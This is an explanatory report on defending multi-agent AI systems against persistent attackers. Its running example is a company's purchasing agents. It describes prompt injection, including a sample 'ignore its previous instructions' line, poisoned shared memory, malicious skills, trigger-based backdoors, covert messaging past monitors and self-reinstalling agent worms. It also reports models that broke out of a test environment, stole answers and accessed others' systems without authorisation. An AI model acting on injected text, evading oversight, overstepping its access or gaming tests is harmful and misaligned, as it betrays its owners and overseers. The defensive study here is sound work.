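# Protecting multi-agent AI systems against advanced persistent threats

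## Groups of AI agents and persistent attackers: the background

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that pass one another messages, share memory and use tools such as email, web browsers and payment services. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often a team working for a state, who picks a target, breaks in quietly and works to stay there. Companies now give groups of agents access to their correspondence, their code and sometimes their money, which makes these groups attractive targets for APTs. Defenders can borrow methods from operating-system security, cryptography and distributed systems design, but most of these methods need some adaptation because the text a language model reads can change what it does next.

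### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's short definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and then describes the loop in detail.

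The program around the model, known as the runtime, waits for an event such as a user's message or a timer. It then assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, relevant entries from long-term memory, the session history and the new request. The model reads the prompt and produces an output. If that output is a tool call, meaning a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and produces its next output. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps, and the runtime then sends a reply. In Pirch and colleagues' example, a user asks for next week's weather in a spreadsheet. The agent calls a weather service, reads the figures it returns and calls a second tool to write the file.

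The model can only write a request to use the weather service or the file. Ordinary software carries out the request, so that software can also block it. But software does not enforce rules in the prompt. If an operator writes "never send files outside the company" into the standing instructions, only the model applies that rule, and later text in the context can override it, as Pirch and colleagues point out. Every tool result adds more text that could do this, because it becomes input to the model's next choice.

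Many runtimes also accept skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a job with the available tools and sometimes come bundled with third-party programs. The model chooses the tool calls as it works, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts, and a reviewer who reads the skill beforehand can predict only roughly what will happen.

### What several agents add

In a typical group, a manager agent splits a task, delegates the parts to other agents and combines the results. The agents may also share a memory, a store of notes that several of them can read and write and that outlasts any single task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct messages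 or by changing a shared environment. This definition covers both delegation and shared memory.

Programs in older distributed systems also exchange messages, but those messages usually follow a rigid format, and the receiver can reject any that do not fit it. Agents often write to each other in free-form language, which gives them much of their flexibility but leaves the receiver with far less to check a message against.

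Take a manufacturing company that has handed its purchasing to five agents with a shared memory.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager agent | Staff requests, the other agents' reports, the company's contracts | Delegate tasks, approve orders |
| Mail reader | Email from suppliers and from anyone else who writes | Summarise messages, write to the shared memory |
| Web researcher | Web pages about suppliers and prices | Report findings, write to the shared memory |
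| Coding agent | The company's purchasing scripts, outside software packages | Change and run those scripts |
| Payments agent | The manager agent's payment orders, supplier records in the shared memory | Send money from the company's account |

The shared memory holds a record for each supplier, including its bank details, and the agents' notes on past orders. An attacker wants to read the company's contracts for a year and redirect one large payment to their own account.

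Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Suppose one agent reads email from strangers but cannot make payments, while another makes payments but reads nothing from outside, and the two share a memory. If the mail reader records a supplier's "new" bank details from a forged email, and the payments agent later looks them up, the forger can redirect the supplier's payment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that many of the threats they discuss follow from the structure of these systems and have not yet been widely seen in practice, but fraudsters have long used this same trick on human accounts clerks.

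### Protocols: agent to tool and agent to agent

Two open protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to its tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) links one agent to another. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the difference with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. Its manager agent reads the stock system through MCP, then negotiates an order with suppliers' agents through A2A. The negotiation can take several turns, for instance if a supplier's agent suggests a substitute.

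In MCP, the application that contains the model is the host. Inside it, clients connect to servers, which are services that offer tools, data and prompt templates. A tool call is a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. Until recently, the client and server had to open a session first. Since the July 2026 version, each request has been self-contained, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The request's header now also includes the tool's name, so a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse a call without parsing the body. The maintainers count nearly half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits, so a weakness in common MCP practice would affect many systems.

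Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and implementers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so application developers are responsible for doing so.

A2A is designed so that a client can work with another agent without seeing its tools, memory, model or plan. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed, failed or waiting for input. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the client and the agent, and an artifact is the task's output.

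Google published A2A in April 2025. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported production use in supply chains, finance and insurance, though this was a press release and an organisation can support a standard without running much on it. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. Common protocols are meant to spare businesses from building each connection by hand, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The closed box is convenient for the same reason, but it limits what defenders can see. The purchasing company can examine the card and answers of a supplier's agent but cannot tell from the protocol whether an intruder already controls the machine behind them.

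### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Often the attacker has no access to the AI system and instead writes something that the system will later process, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

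David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by comparison with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, as a "parameterised query". The database engine then doesn't interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains.

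A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Both reach it as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and it predicts the next token from everything so far. An operator's rule and a stranger's email differ in content and position, but nothing in the mechanism gives one authority over the other. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions, wrap outside text in tags, or scan for known attacks. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about current models, and a different kind of model might overturn it. Deployed software currently does little to compensate. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent runtimes and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted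 data in a single context.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. On this view, the worst an injection can do is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the purchasing system, an attacker could use the web researcher to file false reports and put bad notes in the shared memory, or use the payments agent to steal the company's money.

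### The advanced persistent threat

The standard definition of an advanced persistent threat (APT) comes from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes an adversary that has sophisticated expertise and significant resources and uses several routes of attack, including cyber, physical and deception. The adversary typically tries to establish and extend footholds in the target's systems to steal information, undermine a mission, or position itself to do so later. It pursues these aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance.

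An opportunistic criminal looks for any victim with a weak spot, takes what is there and moves on, so being better protected than other companies is often enough. An APT has chosen a particular company for its contracts, its customers or its place in someone else's supply chain, and will look for another way in if the first is blocked. Prompt injection is one technique an APT may use, along with stolen passwords, tampered software and bribed employees.

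A filter that stops most attacks can still fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose it stops 99 of every 100 injected emails. A criminal who sends one email has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends one every working day for a year makes about 250 attempts, and if each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each failure. The defender can also learn from these failures, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

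Accounts of intrusions usually divide them into stages, though the names vary. The first is entry, through a deceptive email, a flaw in exposed software or a tampered update. The attacker then establishes a foothold, a reusable point of control such as a remote-access program on one computer. The next stage is persistence, in which the attacker steals credentials or creates hidden accounts so that access survives a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. The attacker then explores and spreads from the first compromised component to others, which is called lateral movement. The last stage is theft or sabotage, and the theft may continue for years if the attacker wants a steady supply of information.

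In the purchasing system, an attacker could enter through an email to the mail reader. If the mail reader follows the instructions in the email, the attacker has a foothold. A note planted in the shared memory could then give the attacker persistence, because the runtime may load it into fresh prompts long after the email has gone. The attacker still has to move laterally to the manager agent, which can read the contracts, and get the supplier record changed before the payments agent uses it. Staying inside for a year is a plausible goal. In 2013 the security company Mandiant described a series of intrusions that it attributed to a Chinese army unit. It reported that the attackers had controlled a victim's network for a year on average, and in one case for almost five years. Chinese officials denied any involvement.

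### Basic terms of security and cryptography

Security engineers classify harms by the security property an attacker violates. Confidentiality means only authorised parties can read data, and the attacker who reads the contracts violates it. Integrity means nobody can alter data or actions without authority, and redirecting the payment violates it. Availability means the system works when its users need it. The purchasing attacker has good reason not to disrupt availability, because an outage would prompt people to investigate.

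Every guarantee about these properties depends on a set of components that must work correctly, called the trusted computing base. Engineers try to keep this set small because they have to check all of it. Suppose the company wants a person to approve every payment above €10,000. If a small program between the payments agent and the bank checks for the approval, the trusted computing base includes that program, the operating system and hardware under it, and the accounts of the administrators who can change it. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the payments agent's instructions, the trusted computing base also includes the model, and anyone who can get text into the model's input has a chance to break the guarantee.

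Encryption transforms data with a key so that only someone with the right key can recover it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. With both types, an agent normally has to decrypt a contract before its model can read it, and an attacker who controls the agent can then read it too.

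A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A company that stores a contract's hash can therefore detect later changes to the contract, as long as the attacker cannot also replace the stored hash.

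A digital signature ties a message to a key. The sender typically hashes the message and uses a private key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Jones and Blount note that A2A supports signatures on agent cards, so that a client can verify that nobody has changed the published details. A valid signature is evidence of who signed a message and what they signed, but it isn't evidence that the contents are true. If a forged email leads the mail reader to report false bank details, and the mail reader signs its report, the signature will still be valid.

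## Attackers and the positions they can hold

A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, what the attacker can do, and what the defender assumes the attacker cannot do. Nobody can judge a defence without one, because every defence fails against some attacker. Suppose the purchasing company encrypts the disk that holds its contracts. A burglar who steals the disk can't read them, but an intruder with the administrator's password on the running machine can read them as easily as the manager agent can.

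RAND, an American research institute, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. It adds that organisations without a shared way to calibrate their threat models can end up with very different ideas of what strong security means.

A threat model for a group of agents should specify the attacker's position (the parts of the system they control or can write to) and resources (their money, skill and time). It should also include the people around the agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put a phishing attack on a developer in the same threat model as a poisoned model update or a compromised channel between agents, because any of these can endanger the whole system.

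### Five positions

A content attacker can only write things the agents will read, such as emails or web pages. Anyone with an email account can hold this position. In the purchasing system, a content attacker could send the mail reader a forged notice of new bank details, or publish a page that the web researcher is likely to find. They cannot see the agents' prompts or the shared memory, and may never learn whether the text worked. Redirecting a payment is still a realistic aim, since one false supplier record may be enough. Stealing the contracts is harder because the attacker also needs a way to get them out. The company should therefore watch every tool that sends data outside, including the web researcher's requests for pages.

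A supplier attacker controls a model, tool, skill or software package that the system installs. The purchasing company's coding agent uses outside packages, and a tampered package runs as ordinary code with whatever permissions that agent has. The attacker doesn't have to persuade a model to do anything, so a filter that looks for suspicious text won't help. A tampered model is harder to spot than a tampered package because it could behave normally in every test and change only when a particular phrase appears. The attacker has to wait for the company to install or update the product.

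An insider agent is part of the system but is controlled by an attacker or acts against its owner. An attacker who controls the web researcher has valid credentials and a place in the company's routine. They can read the shared memory, learn how orders normally look, and report one price to the manager agent while recording another for the payments agent. But the web researcher has no tool for sending money, so the attacker still needs to deceive an agent that has one.

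Insider agents can also arise without an outside attacker. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, OpenAI reported that several of its models had chained together vulnerabilities in its research environment and in the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models reached the internet and stole the solutions to a test. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. A defender would face much the same problem as if the models had been working for a spy, because a legitimate component with real access was doing things its owner had not authorised.

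A host attacker controls the operating system or administrator account of the machine an agent runs on. They can read the agent's prompts and keys, rewrite its instructions, change a payment order after the model has produced it, and delete the log entries. The runtime's rules do not constrain them, because they can replace the runtime. If all five agents run on one server, one administrator account is enough to control them all, but if the payments agent has its own machine and administrator, an attacker who takes over the mail reader's machine gains only one insider agent. A dishonest employee of a cloud provider may already have this control without breaking in.

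A hardware attacker has physical access to the machine, such as a technician in the data centre or someone who intercepts a server on its way there. They can copy disks, attach devices that read the machine's memory, or swap components. Some defences rely on the processor to keep a program's secrets from the operating system, and someone with physical access may be able to bypass these in ways a remote intruder can't. But someone has to touch the equipment, which increases the risk of arrest and makes it hard to attack many targets at once.

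These positions are starting points, and a capable attacker will combine them or move from one to another.

### Resources: RAND's five levels

Attackers in the same position can differ greatly in capability. A teenager and an intelligence service, for example, can both be content attackers. Physical attacks can also be cheap, such as one RAND mentions that uses a $180 USB cable to give its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. RAND describes resources separately by sorting offensive operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

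| Level | Operations at this level |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Attempts by amateurs, and completely untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, including capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Attacks by major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists or disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
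| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the capacities of those below it. OC5 is far above what most companies could plan for. It is defined as an effort comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion for the operation and access the state has built up over decades.

OC4 and OC5 operations meet NIST's definition of an APT if the attacker keeps pursuing the target. OC3 operations are borderline. A criminal group that picks one company, enters quietly and stays for months behaves like an APT and may have the expertise of one, but a disgruntled employee who copies files on their last day does not behave like one. The levels apply to operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency could run an OC5 operation against a rival's weapons programme and an OC4 operation against the purchasing company.

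RAND based its assessments on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and scored each from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was at each attacker level. Eight scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can reasonably ignore some attacks unless it expects a state to be interested. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5.

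The scores do not apply to the purchasing system, because RAND considered only theft of weights and left out prompt injection that does not lead to code execution. The levels are more general, and in a later report RAND applied them to protecting the research insights behind AI models.

RAND warns that defenders, who sometimes estimate security by the price of an attack, cannot rely on that estimate against states. An agency that has already built an exploit for another purpose can use it again at little extra cost. A state might therefore use a $500,000 browser exploit to read a manufacturer's contracts, even if nobody would spend that much for the contracts alone.

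### How attacks vary

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues classify attacks on groups of agents by detectability, locality, cascading, time horizon, attributability and reversibility. A persistent attacker benefits most from a long time horizon and low detectability. For example, the attacker could plant a false note in the agents' shared memory in March and wait until September for a large order. Someone reviewing each task separately would probably miss the connection between the note and the order.

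More monitoring may not solve this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can coordinate through messages that look exactly like harmless ones, even to an observer who sees everything they send. If they are right, an attacker who controls both the web researcher and the coding agent could pass instructions between them inside ordinary price reports.

Attributability is whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. After the forged-email fraud, the bank's log will record only the payments agent. A state has a further reason to exploit this because it wants to be able to deny involvement. Locality matters for a similar reason. The attack enters at the mail reader and does its damage at the bank, so someone watching only one of them may see nothing strange.

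A persistent attacker may be more cautious about cascading, in which one compromise sets off others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that injected instructions can spread from agent to agent through a network. This would suit a saboteur, but a spy would risk detection if many agents misbehaved at once. The attacker's goal also affects whether the damage can be undone. If a company notices a fraudulent payment quickly, its bank can sometimes recall the money, but the company can't undo the disclosure of a contract to a competitor.

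### Attackers who use agents

Many recent reports of AI in cyberattacks describe attackers who use agents against ordinary computer systems. Defenders can learn something about attackers' resources from these cases, because agents can do work that would otherwise take a team of people. But the cases provide little evidence about attacks on agents.

The best-known case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools through MCP. One instance of Claude acted as a manager agent, splitting the intrusion into tasks such as vulnerability scanning and assigning them to sub-agents. Their work included reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral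 movement and data collection. Anthropic says people were not directly involved in the tactical execution. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that humans still chose the targets and that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Other attackers soon used similar methods. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group that broke into six Mexican government entities between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped the group at every stage from initial access to lateral movement. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing how attackers had moved from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale.

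Google's next tracker, published on 8 September 2026, describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to run a campaign from there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the campaign compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed the internet addresses they used. The traffic passed through legitimate addresses because it came from the victim's own cloud account.

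State-linked groups also appear in the tracker, though some were still experimenting. One group with links to China used Google's Gemini model to design an automated framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Google saw only attempts to build the framework, and disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Another group used several companies' models to write exploits and deceptive emails. A third hosted a model on compromised cloud systems during an intrusion campaign against American medical facilities, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

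Despite these cases, Google said it had so far seen no attacker use a "fully autonomous" pipeline on a real target, according to Help Net Security. SecurityBrief Asia reports a narrower statement that covers only pipelines exploiting zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. That version would allow for autonomous attacks that use known flaws. In either version, "fully autonomous" is a high bar, since even the six-hour campaign needed a person to break in first and write the instructions.

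Dream, an Israeli security company, said it had recovered the complete workspace of the agents that carried out the July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan. According to Dream's account, as summarised in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026), an autonomous multi-agent framework compromised 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. It then moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, ranking possible routes and looking up alternatives online when a technique failed.

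Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack on government agencies from overseas, but described it as a hybrid of manual work and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. How far the attackers got is also somewhat uncertain. The Straits Times reports that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which is less serious than getting into its systems.

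The ministry did not say where the attack came from. Dream did not name a group either, but its researchers noticed that internal communications linked to the operation were in simplified Chinese, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). This suggests a link to China but is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker can deliberately leave messages in another language.

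The agents' speed impressed outside experts more than their methods did. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents had "invented nothing new" and that familiar identity and software-interface failures had opened every confirmed path. In late October, TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, reached a similar conclusion about three campaigns against organisations in Japan. In one, the attacker used an open-source tool that divided the work among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the tool tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses and produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI compared the work to looking for unlocked doors, which attackers can now do at thousands of places at once.

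For the purchasing company, this means that attackers at OC2 or OC3 can make more attempts, and faster, than their staff numbers would suggest. They may still be less capable than an OC5 attacker, who can also draw on human spies, physical access and undisclosed flaws. These cases don't show agents replacing any of those resources.

### Attackers who target agents

There are fewer public cases of attacks on agents and other AI systems, and most seem to involve attackers seeking money or computing power. TeamPCP, a financially motivated group, has concentrated on the AI supply chain. ITPro reports that it put malicious prompts in its malware to get AI systems to execute commands, and altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend harmful software to developers. If the purchasing company's coding agent chose a package based on such a description, a content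 attacker would become a supplier attacker without deceiving any person.

In May 2026 an attacker targeted Bankr, a wallet assistant that makes cryptocurrency transactions on command. According to Il Foglio, the attacker sent the wallet a digital token that unlocked wider permissions, then stole about $175,000. The payments agent is exposed to the same kind of attack if something from outside can change its permissions.

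Other attackers want the computing power. According to Google, the cost of good models and hardware is one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks, and stealing access avoids that cost. Help Net Security reports that Google found a server on which someone was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. One of the three campaigns in Japan was also designed to target AI workflow platforms, apparently to obtain cheap model capacity. A thief who only wants free computing may have no interest in the victim's contracts, but a spy could also use the stolen access.

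None of these cases shows a state actor holding a long-term foothold inside a victim's multi-agent AI system. GTG-1002 ran its own agents. In Taiwan, the attackers left themselves a way back in through a flaw in an authentication service, which is ordinary software. TeamPCP and the Bankr attacker did target AI systems, but neither was a long espionage operation by a state. The central threat here is therefore an extrapolation from two things defenders have seen separately: states that stay inside ordinary networks for years, and attackers who manipulate agents for quick gains.

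The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance. According to RAND, most APTs go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Groups of agents with access to valuable data are also so new that a multi-year intrusion may not have been found yet.

### How much existing security frameworks cover

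Published frameworks, which list threats and recommended safeguards, can help a company build its threat model. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 of these frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. To identify the threats, they compiled a technical description of how companies build multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to think like an attacker about each component and explain how each threat differed from known risks to a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. An NVIDIA-certified professional in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the team organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning and data leakage.

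An approval screen can show a single button for what looks like a simple action, even though pressing it causes one agent to call a payment service and another to change a financial database. In the purchasing system, someone might approve "update supplier" without realising that this also releases a payment.

The team scored every framework on every item on a three-point scale. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, came first with 65.3% coverage. It was strongest on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led on development and operation. Coverage was poorest for non-determinism, where the same input can lead an agent to different actions. Its mean score was 1.231, below the 2 that the team treated as the minimum. Data leakage averaged 1.340. Five items received no coverage from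 any framework.

Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which seems inconsistent with OWASP's overall 65.3%. The two claims would be consistent if the percentage is an average score divided by a maximum of three, since the average would then be 1.96, just short of 2. In that case, 65.3% does not mean that OWASP's guidance deals with about two-thirds of the threats.

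Using AI to generate the threats is a bigger problem, because a model asked for threats will keep producing them whether or not an attacker would bother with them, and a plausibility review cannot show which ones are likely. Some items also overlap. For example, two describe suggestions in a user interface that run tools without telling the user. And because the model was prompted for threats unlike those already documented for single models, older frameworks were bound to score badly. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, since all 16 frameworks were scored against the same list.

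## How an intrusion enters, stays in and spreads through a group of agents

Suppose the attacker who wants to redirect one of the purchasing company's payments starts by attaching a forged price list to an email that seems to come from the company's steel supplier. The attack then takes six weeks, and every step depends on a mistaken assumption about what the agents can trust.

| Day | What happens | Trust assumption that fails |
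|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail reader opens the price list. One paragraph tells purchasing systems to record a new bank account, and the mail reader follows it. | A document contains only information, so reading it is harmless. |
| 1 | The mail reader writes in the shared memory that the supplier has confirmed new bank details. | The shared memory is reliable because only the company's own agents write to it. |
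| 40 | The company orders steel. The manager agent finds the supplier's record, sees nothing unusual and approves the payment. | Someone checked the record when it was new. |
| 41 | The payments agent looks up the account number and sends the money. | An order from the manager agent has already passed every necessary check. |

Without logging in to anything, the attacker entered through the price list, persisted through the false record, and moved laterally because the payments agent relied on the other agents. Defenders need to treat these steps separately, because stopping one may not undo another. For example, if someone had spotted the forgery on day 2 and deleted the email, the false record would still have been there on day 40.

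### Entry

In the first failure in the table, an agent does not keep commands separate from the content it is working on. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction boundary collapse and lists it as the main mechanism behind both indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which users write prompts that get around a model's safety training.

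Injected content can be an image as well as text. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) put an attack into a screenshot on a web page that had no machine-readable text. Groups of agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework tried to run the attackers' code in 27% to 36% of tests, depending on how the agents took turns. A scanner that checks only the text of web pages would have missed the attack.

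A supplier attacker can enter by publishing a malicious skill. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent runtime, has a public marketplace called ClawHub where any user can publish skills. Zhang, Wei and colleagues explain in *AgentWorm* (2026) that ClawHub scans for malware automatically but does not require anyone to review the code, and that an installed skill runs with all of the agent's privileges. They ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network, testing combinations of three entry routes, three harmful payloads and five language models. The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those that used a malicious skill. Some models blocked certain payloads, but the malicious skills got past the safety reasoning of all five.

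A likely reason is that skills normally consist of instructions. A model that follows an installed skill is usually doing what the user wants, and a request to edit the agent's configuration can look like ordinary setup. Malicious skills are also hard for malware scanners to detect, because the harmful part can be a paragraph of plain English.

With software packages, an attacker can also target the agent's decision about what to install, as TeamPCP did with its altered package descriptions.

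A backdoored model is one that has been tampered with so that it responds to a secret trigger. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by luck. If it is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. Backdoored agents could send the hidden messages that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn about. In their hypothetical scenario, two such agents use a shared message board to coordinate their deception of a human user. The purchasing company would be particularly exposed if all five of its agents used the same model, because one trigger phrase in the shared memory could then affect every agent that read it.

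### Persistence

An attacker who wants to outlast a single session has to leave something that later sessions will load. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the pattern with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

where ≺ means "happens before". At time t₁, an agent writes text that an attacker has influenced to a file f. At t₂, the runtime loads f into a model's prompt. At t₃, the model takes a high-risk action. Months can pass between these events, and the agent can complete any number of unrelated tasks in the meantime.

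Engineers usually restrict write access to protect integrity and read access to protect confidentiality. But when a language model reads a file, the contents can change what the model does next, so Zha and Wang treat reading as a threat to integrity as well. In the purchasing system, the false bank record does no harm until an agent reads it.

Zha and Wang built a program that searches an agent framework's source code for files and other stored text that could fit this pattern. They ran it on three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed to give the maintainers time to fix the problems. It found 31 candidates. The frameworks loaded 26 into the part of the prompt that normally carries the user's request and five into the standing instructions. Models complied with planted text more often when it appeared as part of the user's request, although they give no exact rates.

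Scheduled tasks are especially useful to an attacker. Some runtimes wake an agent at intervals to check a file of pending jobs, so the model rereads any text planted in that file without anyone sending another message. Attackers can use configuration files in a similar way. OpenClaw starts every session by loading files that set out the agent's personality and operating rules, and it does not check who last changed them. Zhang and colleagues got agents to copy the attack into their own startup instructions, so it ran again at every restart. One version told the agent to fetch new orders from a web address, which would let an attacker change the goal without infecting the agent again.

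Shared memory is less dependable for the attacker, who has to wait for a task that retrieves the false entry. But a claim can become more persuasive once it is in memory, as Ahn and Chang found in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026). They studied teams of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and then voting. Whenever a team answered correctly, the system saved its discussion to a shared memory. Before each new question, the system showed the agents the three most similar saved discussions.

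One of the three agents was malicious. It helped the team with ten earlier questions, but added a false "correction" about a future question to up to three of its answers. The table shows how often the team then chose the attacker's wrong answer to that question, as a percentage of the questions the team got right without an attack.

| How the false claim reached the team | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MedMCQA (medicine) |
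|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious agent stated it during the debate | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| It was in the shared memory, and the malicious agent had left | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| It was in the shared memory, and the malicious agent pointed to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The other agents usually rejected the claim when the malicious agent simply stated it, because they treated it as one agent's opinion. They sometimes followed the same claim when it appeared as stored guidance from a past success, even after noting evidence for the right answer. On one medical question, an agent correctly identified the drug that was a problem for patients with heart disease, then gave the answer in the stored guidance instead. The attack worked least well on reasoning questions, probably because the agents could work out the answer themselves. They can't check a bank account number that way.

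Ahn and Chang also tried a memory system that organises past discussions and retrieves them more selectively. It reduced the full attack's success rate to between 22.2% and 39.5%. An auditing agent that reviewed the discussions afterwards helped least on medical questions. With the simpler memory, 67.2% of attacks on these questions succeeded without the auditor flagging anything. Ahn and Chang suggest that the auditor could not verify specialist claims from the transcript alone.

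The attacker in this experiment knew which question was coming and controlled one of the agents from the start. A real intruder may have neither advantage, but can predict that the purchasing company will pay its steel supplier again, and can use a forged document to get a false record written. The company also has no answer key to check its records against, so it might store any order that arrived on time as a success, even if some of the notes made along the way were false.

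Stolen credentials let an attacker return without using the agents. One of Zhang and colleagues' payloads collected a machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. An attacker who stole a key to the purchasing company's email service could log in directly, even after the company cleaned the shared memory.

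### Lateral movement

Intruders in an ordinary network often move between computers by stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws, but in a group of agents they may only need to get one agent to pass on a message. The manager agent usually reads status reports from the other agents to decide which one acts next, and on what. Triedman and colleagues showed how an outsider can hijack this sequence of decisions, which is called the group's control flow.

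In the basic attack, a user asks the group to open a file that contains the attacker's code and a false error message saying that nobody can view the contents without running the file as a program. The agent that reads the file reports the error, as it should. The manager agent looks for a way round the problem and tells another agent to run the file. The instruction now seems to come from inside the group, although the attacker wrote it.

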